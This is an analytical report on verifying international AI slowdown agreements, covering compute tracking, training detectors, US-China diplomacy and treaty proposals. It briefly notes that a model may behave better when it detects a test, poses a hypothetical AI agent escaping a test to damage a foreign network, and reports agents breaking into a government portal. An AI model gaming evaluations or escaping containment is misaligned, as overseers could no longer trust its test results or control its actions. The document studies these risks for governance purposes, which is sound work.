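Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their own position. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set standards for everyone "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that failing to do so would show they wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules written to serve the companies they are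 supposed to restrain.

Sacks's test cannot distinguish a sincere company from a cynical one. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that badly wants everyone to slow down will refuse to do so alone, and so will one that only wants to burden its rivals. Altman's decision to put off selling shares is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, because it delayed a large gain. But he also had other reasons to wait, since investors might have been wary so soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

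Gomez's objection is harder to answer, because if every company slows equally, the leaders stay in the lead. Gan notes that a common rule would also free up computing power to serve customers, so the leading companies could sell more of their existing AI models while spending less on replacing them. That would make the agreement easier for them to keep, but cartels also profit this way, by agreeing to compete less. Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it can't show whether the extra service would help customers more than the delay in better AI models would hurt them.

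The design of the limit affects who benefits. A cap on each company's rate of progress keeps companies in their current order, while a cap on model capability holds back only those that have reached it and lets the others catch up, as the weaker firm does when firms pace themselves in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Smaller developers would have less reason to object to a capability cap, but the leaders would have to give up an advantage they might not recover. A capability cap would also leave more companies level, which would make the race more dangerous if the agreement later broke down.

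## What can be verified in AI development?

Rivals can already trace most AI chips and find most large data centres, but they cannot yet prove to one another what those chips are doing. A promise to stop research is even harder to check, because a small group can make progress with little hardware.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, inspectors must check both that a party's declared computing follows the rules and that the party has no undeclared large-scale computing. The evidence could come from security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between them, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These sources are largely independent, so one may catch what another misses.

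### How much computing power does a party have?

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that frontier AI needs enormous numbers of them, because the computing power used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

Under an agreement, each party would declare its chips and their locations. Inspectors would compare the declaration with sales and customs records, then visit data centres to check a sample. If a country declared a million chips but had moved 20,000 of them elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 150 serial numbers chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. Sampling declared chips cannot, however, reveal chips that the country never declared.

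New AI chips are easier to track than those already in use. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) therefore expect that inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Of the world's 20.2 million existing frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres of only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

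Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for the size of its building. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are easier to hide, since a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

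Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records may not expose such sites, because a state might power them off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of some naval reactors.

Whether a small hidden site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, a violator would reach these limits in the following times:

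| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5 months | About 790 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | About 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Inspectors enforcing the higher limit need to find only enormous sites. The lower limit would also stop models that are far less capable, but someone could break it within a year using a single container.

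Better algorithms make every agreement harder to verify, because they reduce the computing power a given capability requires. If the requirement fell by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 3,300 next year and 370 after three years. Within the first year, the site needed would become too small for satellites to identify reliably. Algorithmic research is even harder to detect, since much of it consists of ideas and small experiments.

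### Is a large training run under way?

A party can train a forbidden model on chips it has declared by diverting them from serving customers, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are.

Electricity use is one clue to whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the data centre's power use rises and falls with it. Serving customers doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

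*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide training, the detector recognized at least 96 per cent of simulated runs from five minutes of readings. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests with that disguise, the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to train an equally good model.

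In simulation, the daily check flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent cases. With 300 monitored data centres, that would mean about two false alarms a week, which inspectors could investigate. But nobody has yet tried the method at a real data centre, where other machinery with a similar rhythm could also trigger false alarms.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a sensor to a real chip's power cable, recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and built a monitor that raised an alarm at anything different. The monitor found all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if one every 8.8 hours is typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, so inspectors would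 have to look for alarms from many chips at once.

The monitor also depends on uncontaminated recordings of permitted work. Kimpson found that if forbidden work contaminates these recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test the monitor with training they run themselves, but this does not expose every kind of contamination.

A second method records what enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices on every outgoing cable that compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. Inspectors keep the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. If inspectors later ask about a particular hour, the operator has to produce data that match the hash, so it cannot invent an innocent record afterwards. The aim is to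 stop a party from secretly sending the results of a forbidden run out of the building. The method does not cover data centres that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors can also rerun part of a declared job. The operator saves the state of its model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculation on chips they trust and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the intervals in a long record are false, rerunning 60 chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. Because an operator could leave a forbidden run out of its declaration, inspectors must also compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems, including how to recognize data and code designed to fool the check.

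Checking only the total amount of computation would be simpler. Wasil and colleagues explain in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that energy readings can give a rough estimate of how many operations a data centre has performed. But according to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post, totals will probably not be enough. A party could report the right amount of training and still have trained the wrong model.

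Governments might instead let chips run AI models for customers but make training on them impractical. One proposal in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained version of a model before anyone could move it elsewhere. The paper guesses that such measures would take about a year to introduce and that developers would need at least another year to get around them. AI that speeds up research could help developers do so sooner.

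### Did the developer test the model before using it?

Developers do not want to hand their models to a rival's inspectors, who in turn are reluctant to reveal their tests in advance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes that the two sides build and guard a neutral data centre together. The developer gives inspectors a hash of the model it plans to release, then loads the model into the data centre. Inspectors load their tests, and only the results come out. They later compare the hash with that of the model customers are using, and a mismatch shows that the developer released a different one.

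Some AI chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which can keep data hidden from the chip's operator while the chip runs an agreed program. This could make some verification possible sooner, but Harack and colleagues want more research into whether it can withstand the most sophisticated attacks.

Even perfect verification would show only that a particular model passed particular tests. The tests may miss a danger, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

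A rule about release also doesn't cover models a developer keeps for itself. A company could use an unreleased model for months to speed up its research while its public products stayed within every limit. Resident evaluators are the most direct check on this. With access to internal systems, they could see which jobs are running, how many chips each uses and how well unreleased models score. They could also notice if a team submitted capability experiments after it was supposed to stop. The forum post *An international AI slowdown is ready whenever politicians* argues that this access would be easy to arrange because companies already save logs of experiments, computing jobs and employees' screens.

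That is too optimistic if a party intends to cheat. Evaluators see only the logs they receive, so they could miss a secret team working on a separate system. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, the outside teams at OpenAI cannot read internal messages. This difference would also matter, because messages can show why somebody ran an experiment, which a job log may not.

### Has capability research stopped?

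Intent matters most when checking a research pause. An experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and the chips and power readings look the same whatever the researchers hope to learn.

Inspectors therefore have to rely more on people. They can interview researchers, track where prominent ones work and reward insiders who report violations. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial fraud whistleblowers as a precedent. Whistleblowers in a secret state project would face much greater danger. They would need a way to reach inspectors without going through their own government, and protection afterwards for themselves and their families.

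Suppose 200 people know about a violation and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in any month. The chance of at least one report is 70 per cent within six months and 91 per cent within 12. If only 20 people know, the chances fall to 11 and 21 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which overstates the chances because a government would choose loyal staff. Large projects are thus easier to expose than a small algorithms team because they need more chips and more people.

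### Which methods are ready?

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not reliably verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They assume rapid algorithmic progress and training spread across many small sites. Their plan still depends partly on intelligence agencies to catch undeclared sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to become intractable as the necessary sites get smaller. The five-year estimate is therefore more convincing for known data centres than for hidden ones.

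*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on chip meters, proofs of training and privacy-preserving checks that are not yet good enough for regulators to use.

| Method | State of development in late 2026 | Estimated preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | In use in other fields | Less than a year |
| Satellite images | Tested on known data centres | Usable now for large, unconcealed sites |
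| International chip register | Partial public counts, but no register | No firm estimate |
| Power and current sensors | Measured on single chips, simulated for a data centre | Perhaps several months for simple devices |
| Network recording devices | Design | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration |
| Rerunning training records | Proposed, with unsolved problems | Needs trusted chips and more research |
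| Neutral data centre | Design | A few years for a complete system |
| New security features inside chips | Mostly designs | Several years, since new chips must replace old ones |

A demonstration device needs much more work before a government would trust it with national security. Opponents have to attack it, engineers have to repair the faults those attacks expose, and somebody has to install it in every relevant data centre. An agreement signed next year would have to start with human sources, satellites and chip counts, and add sensors as they became trustworthy.

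### Hardware that blocks a violation

So far these methods only reveal what a party has done. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider chips that could also limit what a party does next. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor, which could report on the chip's work or block work that breaks the rules.

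Rival countries would have to trust this processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could make its own version and that every device could contain both. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, this sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If they had tampered with 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

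The difference between detecting and blocking matters most when a party suddenly quits. If the agreement only detects violations, the party can expel the inspectors and start training that day on every chip it owns. The others know immediately, but in month 24 of the pause in Gan's example they have only 5.7 months to respond. If locks on the chips block training, the party must first defeat them or obtain new chips. If that took six months, catching up would then take another 4.6 months by Gan's equations, so the others would have about 10.5 months in all.

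Blocking is therefore more stable in principle, but only if the remaining parties can unlock their own chips quickly. If their chips stay locked for six months too, they gain nothing. But if one party's departure unlocks everyone's chips, a government that wants to race has a reason to claim that its rival has left. A government might also reject chips that a rival could switch off in a crisis. The worst case is a secret flaw in the locks. The side that knew of it could unlock all its chips at once, after the others had trusted the hardware and relaxed their inspections. Chips with these locks would therefore still need inspections for as long as the agreement lasted.

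### A secret training run, month by month

Suppose country B breaks the pause by training a more capable model on chips it had declared were for serving customers. Country A has human sources, satellite images, and access to records, which inspectors review every three months, but it has no sensors in B's data centres. A needs two months to restart its own programme. The dates below are assumed, to show how delays add up.

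| Month of the secret run | What A sees | What A can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every chip is present and satellite images look normal | Nothing |
| 2 | B's customers complain of slow service | Demand may be high |
| 3 | Declared work explains only 80 per cent of the electricity used | Something is missing from the records |
| 4 | An engineer reports a secret run | A violation is likely |
| 6 | B hands over detailed records after delaying for two months | Inspectors can start checking |
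| 7 | A rerun of the records does not match B's declaration | B has cheated |
| 9 | A's own programme is running again | The response is complete |

At the start of the pause, A's response window is 12 months, so A finishes responding with three months to spare. Around month 23 of the pause, the window is six months, and the same response comes three months too late. A could still meet the shorter deadline by beginning its restart in month 4, but it would have to act on the engineer's word. If A had kept its programme ready to restart within two weeks, it could wait until the middle of month 5. Even then it would not have B's records, so the agreement would have to treat B's delay in providing them as a violation.

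If power sensors raised an alarm in the first few days, A could spend a month asking for an explanation and another inspecting the data centre, and still finish restarting just after month 4. That is almost two months before the shorter of the two windows closes.

B could avoid the sensors by training at a hidden site, but it would probably have fewer chips there. By Gan's equations, a site with a tenth of the research computing power B had at the start of the pause, and no new chips, would need about 24 months to catch up instead of 12, which would give A much longer to find it through human sources. Any algorithmic improvements or untracked chips that reached the site would shorten the catch-up time.

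## What have governments promised each other about AI?

Governments have promised each other to discuss the risks of AI, to warn of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. None has promised the others to slow AI development, so none yet needs the inspections a pause would require.

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognized that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and to develop safety policies, which could differ by country, but they set no limit on what anyone could build.

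At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on AI safety, partly through a network of public safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to work out when a model would pose severe risks without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit. China did not sign either document.

The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, but this broke no promise because the ministers had promised only to try. About 60 governments and organizations, including China, signed the statement, which called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Britain objected that the statement was too vague about global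 governance and did too little on national security.

In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mainly about spreading access to AI and its economic benefits. It relied on voluntary initiatives.

The United States signed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts but not the Paris one, although none of the three would have stopped an American developer from training a model. Its choices are better evidence of its attitude to regulation than of how hard the promises are to keep. The agreements are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, and a government would find it quite hard to break one.

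### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

Neither government would let the other inspect its nuclear command system, since an inspector might learn how to disable it. But the promise does not need much checking, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The main temptation is to automate retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make a counterstrike possible even if an attack had killed its leaders. A government that feared such an attack today might let software take over more of the decision to retaliate, and its rival would probably not find out.

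### The September agreement

Donald Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November. The two sides had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other.

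Xinhua's Chinese-language account (2026) of the talks on 24 September mentions the dialogue, human control and the prevention of misuse, but not the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that two days later both governments confirmed the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted.

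### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the result differently. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This leaves the scope of the promise uncertain. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

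Trump spoke of a wider understanding with Xi. He told NBC that they both favored at least minimal guardrails. When asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulated for safety and would work on sensible rules, the Taiwanese news site UDN (2026) reported. Back in Washington, he announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

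In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump names AI, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. The only joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and it mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. The White House had said in September that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua uses that term only for Trump's remarks and keeps "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

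Xinhua's silence does not prove Bessent wrong, since its September account also left out a channel that Beijing soon confirmed. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. China would also lose little reputation by ignoring a promise that only an American official had announced. By Lipson's test, an agreement needs promises or actions from both sides, and there is much stronger public evidence of these for the incident channel than for the military understanding.

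The declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day covers nuclear risks but not AI, according to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Who would want to break these promises?

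An incident channel is close to a game of pure coordination, where the parties want the same result and only have to agree on how to reach it, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Neither government gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. The danger is real, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into an Australian government portal, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

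Even so, a government may prefer to keep quiet about an accident. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and damages a Chinese network. If China traces the damage to the United States without having received a warning, there is a 20 per cent chance that it will retaliate and do 50 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. Calling Beijing first would prevent retaliation but do 4 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets. The United States therefore does better to call only if it thinks there is more than a 40 per cent chance that China will trace the damage, and it might hide an accident that China is less likely to trace. A country could also launch a deliberate attack and use the channel to call it an accident. The two governments could reduce both problems by listing the incidents they must report and the evidence they must provide.

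Sharing methods for testing models carries a similarly small risk. Each side gains if the other catches dangerous faults, but a test for hacking ability can reveal what its designers know about hacking. The two sides can begin with tests they would be willing to publish.

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is more tempting to break. If both sides wait for human approval, neither is at a speed disadvantage. But a side that secretly lets software fire without approval could gain an advantage in a fast drone battle, and its rival, fearing this, would want to do the same. An observer who sees a drone fire usually cannot tell whether a person approved the shot. An officer who approves hundreds of targets at a few seconds each might meet the wording of the promise while adding little judgement.

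| Promise | Closest game | Gain from breaking it | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Harmony | Almost none | Mostly public policies |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Harmony, unless a government fears losing its leaders in an attack | Usually small | Almost nothing |
| Incident channel | Coordination | Avoiding embarrassment | Only incidents it can trace |
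| Shared testing methods | Coordination | Keeping a few secrets | Whether the tests it receives are useful |
| Humans in other military decisions | Prisoner's dilemma, if speed decides battles | Faster weapons | Very little |
| Pause or speed limit (not yet promised) | Prisoner's dilemma in Gan's example | A possible decisive lead | Large projects more easily than small ones |

Governments have so far made the most progress where they had the least reason to cheat. The 2015 US-China understanding on commercial hacking gave China more reason to cheat, because complying meant forgoing valuable secrets, and American officials were alleging violations within about three years.

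### Cooperation alongside rivalry

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in overseas data centres. Global Times (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The most advanced Nvidia chip China could still buy under licence was the H200, from the company's second tier. Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips.

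The chip limits could make a future pause easier to enforce. In Gan's model, a follower with less computing power takes longer to catch up in secret, which would give the United States more time to respond to a breakout. But the limits also complicate negotiations, because the most obvious reward Washington could offer for Chinese restraint is more chips, which would let China cheat faster.

Controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump pointed out. Foreign inspectors would probably find those chips harder to count.

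The two governments also have different reasons to resist a slowdown. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay ahead. China is trying to catch up, so a freeze that left it permanently behind would have little appeal. Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the autumn meetings mentions a slower pace of development. In September Xi said that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds more like an objection to export controls than an offer to stop. If the leader accepts only a cap on the rate of progress and the follower accepts only a cap on capability, they could fail to agree on a limit even if both fear a race.

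Trump rejected what he called "globalist" regulation of AI in a speech in Shenzhen the day he met Xi. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's request for human control. Trump's position does not rule out guardrails that two governments agree on, but it makes an international inspection body unlikely while he is in office.

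The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami on 14–15 December 2026. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that Washington has narrowed the agenda to its own economic priorities. *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) reports that the main themes include new technologies, deregulation and energy. American officials said in September that they would press other members not to create new bodies to govern AI, though Canada planned to argue for public safety as well as innovation. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan points out that governments often cite its agreed language when they act at home.

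Trump and Xi may also meet in Miami, although Trump has said only that China will be represented. They will have trade to settle too, since their truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Linking trade to AI could give each side another way to punish a violation, but a tariff dispute could then end an AI agreement that both sides were keeping.

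### Proposals for a stronger agreement

Amodei's September essay sets out four possible levels of agreement among governments, from easiest to hardest. The AI Futures Project's Plan A and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, both go beyond his first two levels. The table lists checks and responses that would suit each restraint in Amodei's levels. The standards body is Amodei's own suggestion.

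| Proposal | Restraint | Checks | Response to a breach | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, level 1 | Ban narrow, dangerous uses such as making biological weapons | Tests of released models | Exposure or sanctions | Does not slow the race |
| Amodei, level 2 | Test models before release | Possibly a global standards body | Exclusion from markets | Misses models kept for internal use |
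| Amodei, level 3 | Limit the speed at which AI improves itself | Evaluators inside laboratories | Lifting the limit for everyone | Speed is hard to measure |
| Amodei, level 4 | Slow or pause AI development as a whole | Chip counts and data-centre inspections | Resuming development | Large gain from secret cheating |
| Plan A | Stop advancing the best models from 2035 to 2040 | Chip counts and data-centre audits | Resuming development, in Gan's analysis | Less time to respond each month |
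| MIRI draft treaty | Ban large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, checks on chip use, whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Little political support, and a risk of war |

Amodei's first level meets the most important condition for lasting cooperation, because neither government wants ordinary users to make biological weapons. Some developers would still find it harder to comply than others. A company that runs its model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, but one that publishes the model's weights cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. Tests of public models also would not reveal a secret military programme like the one the Soviet Union ran for years in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

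At the second level, governments would require developers to test models for dangers such as hacking before releasing them. A cheater would gain a few weeks or months in the market, and the others could respond by barring its products. This combination is fairly favourable to cooperation, but the rule would not cover models that developers keep for themselves.

The third level would restrain recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei regards this as an especially dangerous form of progress. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. He compares this limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

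A simple calculation supports part of his argument. Suppose two equal rivals need a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress to win. If both have agreed to pause, a cheater working at full speed builds that lead in 12 months. If both may advance at half speed, the cheater needs 24 months, because its honest rival makes 12 months of progress in that time. A speed limit can therefore allow more time to respond than a pause. But it would be harder to monitor, because inspectors would have to distinguish permitted research from slightly faster research in the same laboratories. Both sides' capabilities would also keep growing, so the limit would help only if safety research kept up.

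Amodei considers the fourth level the hardest to achieve. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that even the coordination needed for a slowdown was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She was judging the politics, which could change after a serious accident, not arguing that the two sides would gain nothing.

Plan A is a more specific version of a pause. Its main strength is that it leaves time to prepare inspections. If the United States and China reached agreement in 2029, they would have six years to prepare before pausing in 2035, slightly more than Harack and colleagues think they would need. But the two governments would have to avoid superintelligence in the meantime. Gan's illustrative pause also stops being worth its monitoring cost after 18.9 months, less than a third of the planned 60.

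The plan would also have to survive American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. If each had a one in five chance of producing a government determined to race, the plan would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both.

The MIRI draft treaty would restrict AI development before models become more powerful. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 required in 2023. Existing AI products could stay in use. Because a small cluster can exceed such a low limit, the treaty would require every group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, to be in monitored facilities. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

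The treaty goes further than Plan A in preventing evasion. If members stopped the relevant research as well as the training, better algorithms would be less likely to reduce the hardware a cheater needs. But enforcing a research ban requires knowing what people are working on, which is the hardest thing for inspectors to establish. The treaty would also make governments responsible for thousands of small clusters in universities and companies, so they would probably face many unintentional breaches.

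Under the draft treaty, members could use trade restrictions and diplomacy against any state, member or not, that tried to build superintelligence, with cyber sabotage or military force as a last resort. This threat might work against a small country, but against a nuclear power it would run the same risk of escalation as the sabotage strategy of Hendrycks and his co-authors. The MIRI researchers think their proposal would have been technically sufficient when they published it in 2025, but they acknowledge that governments lacked the political will to adopt it and that advances in AI could make it less effective.
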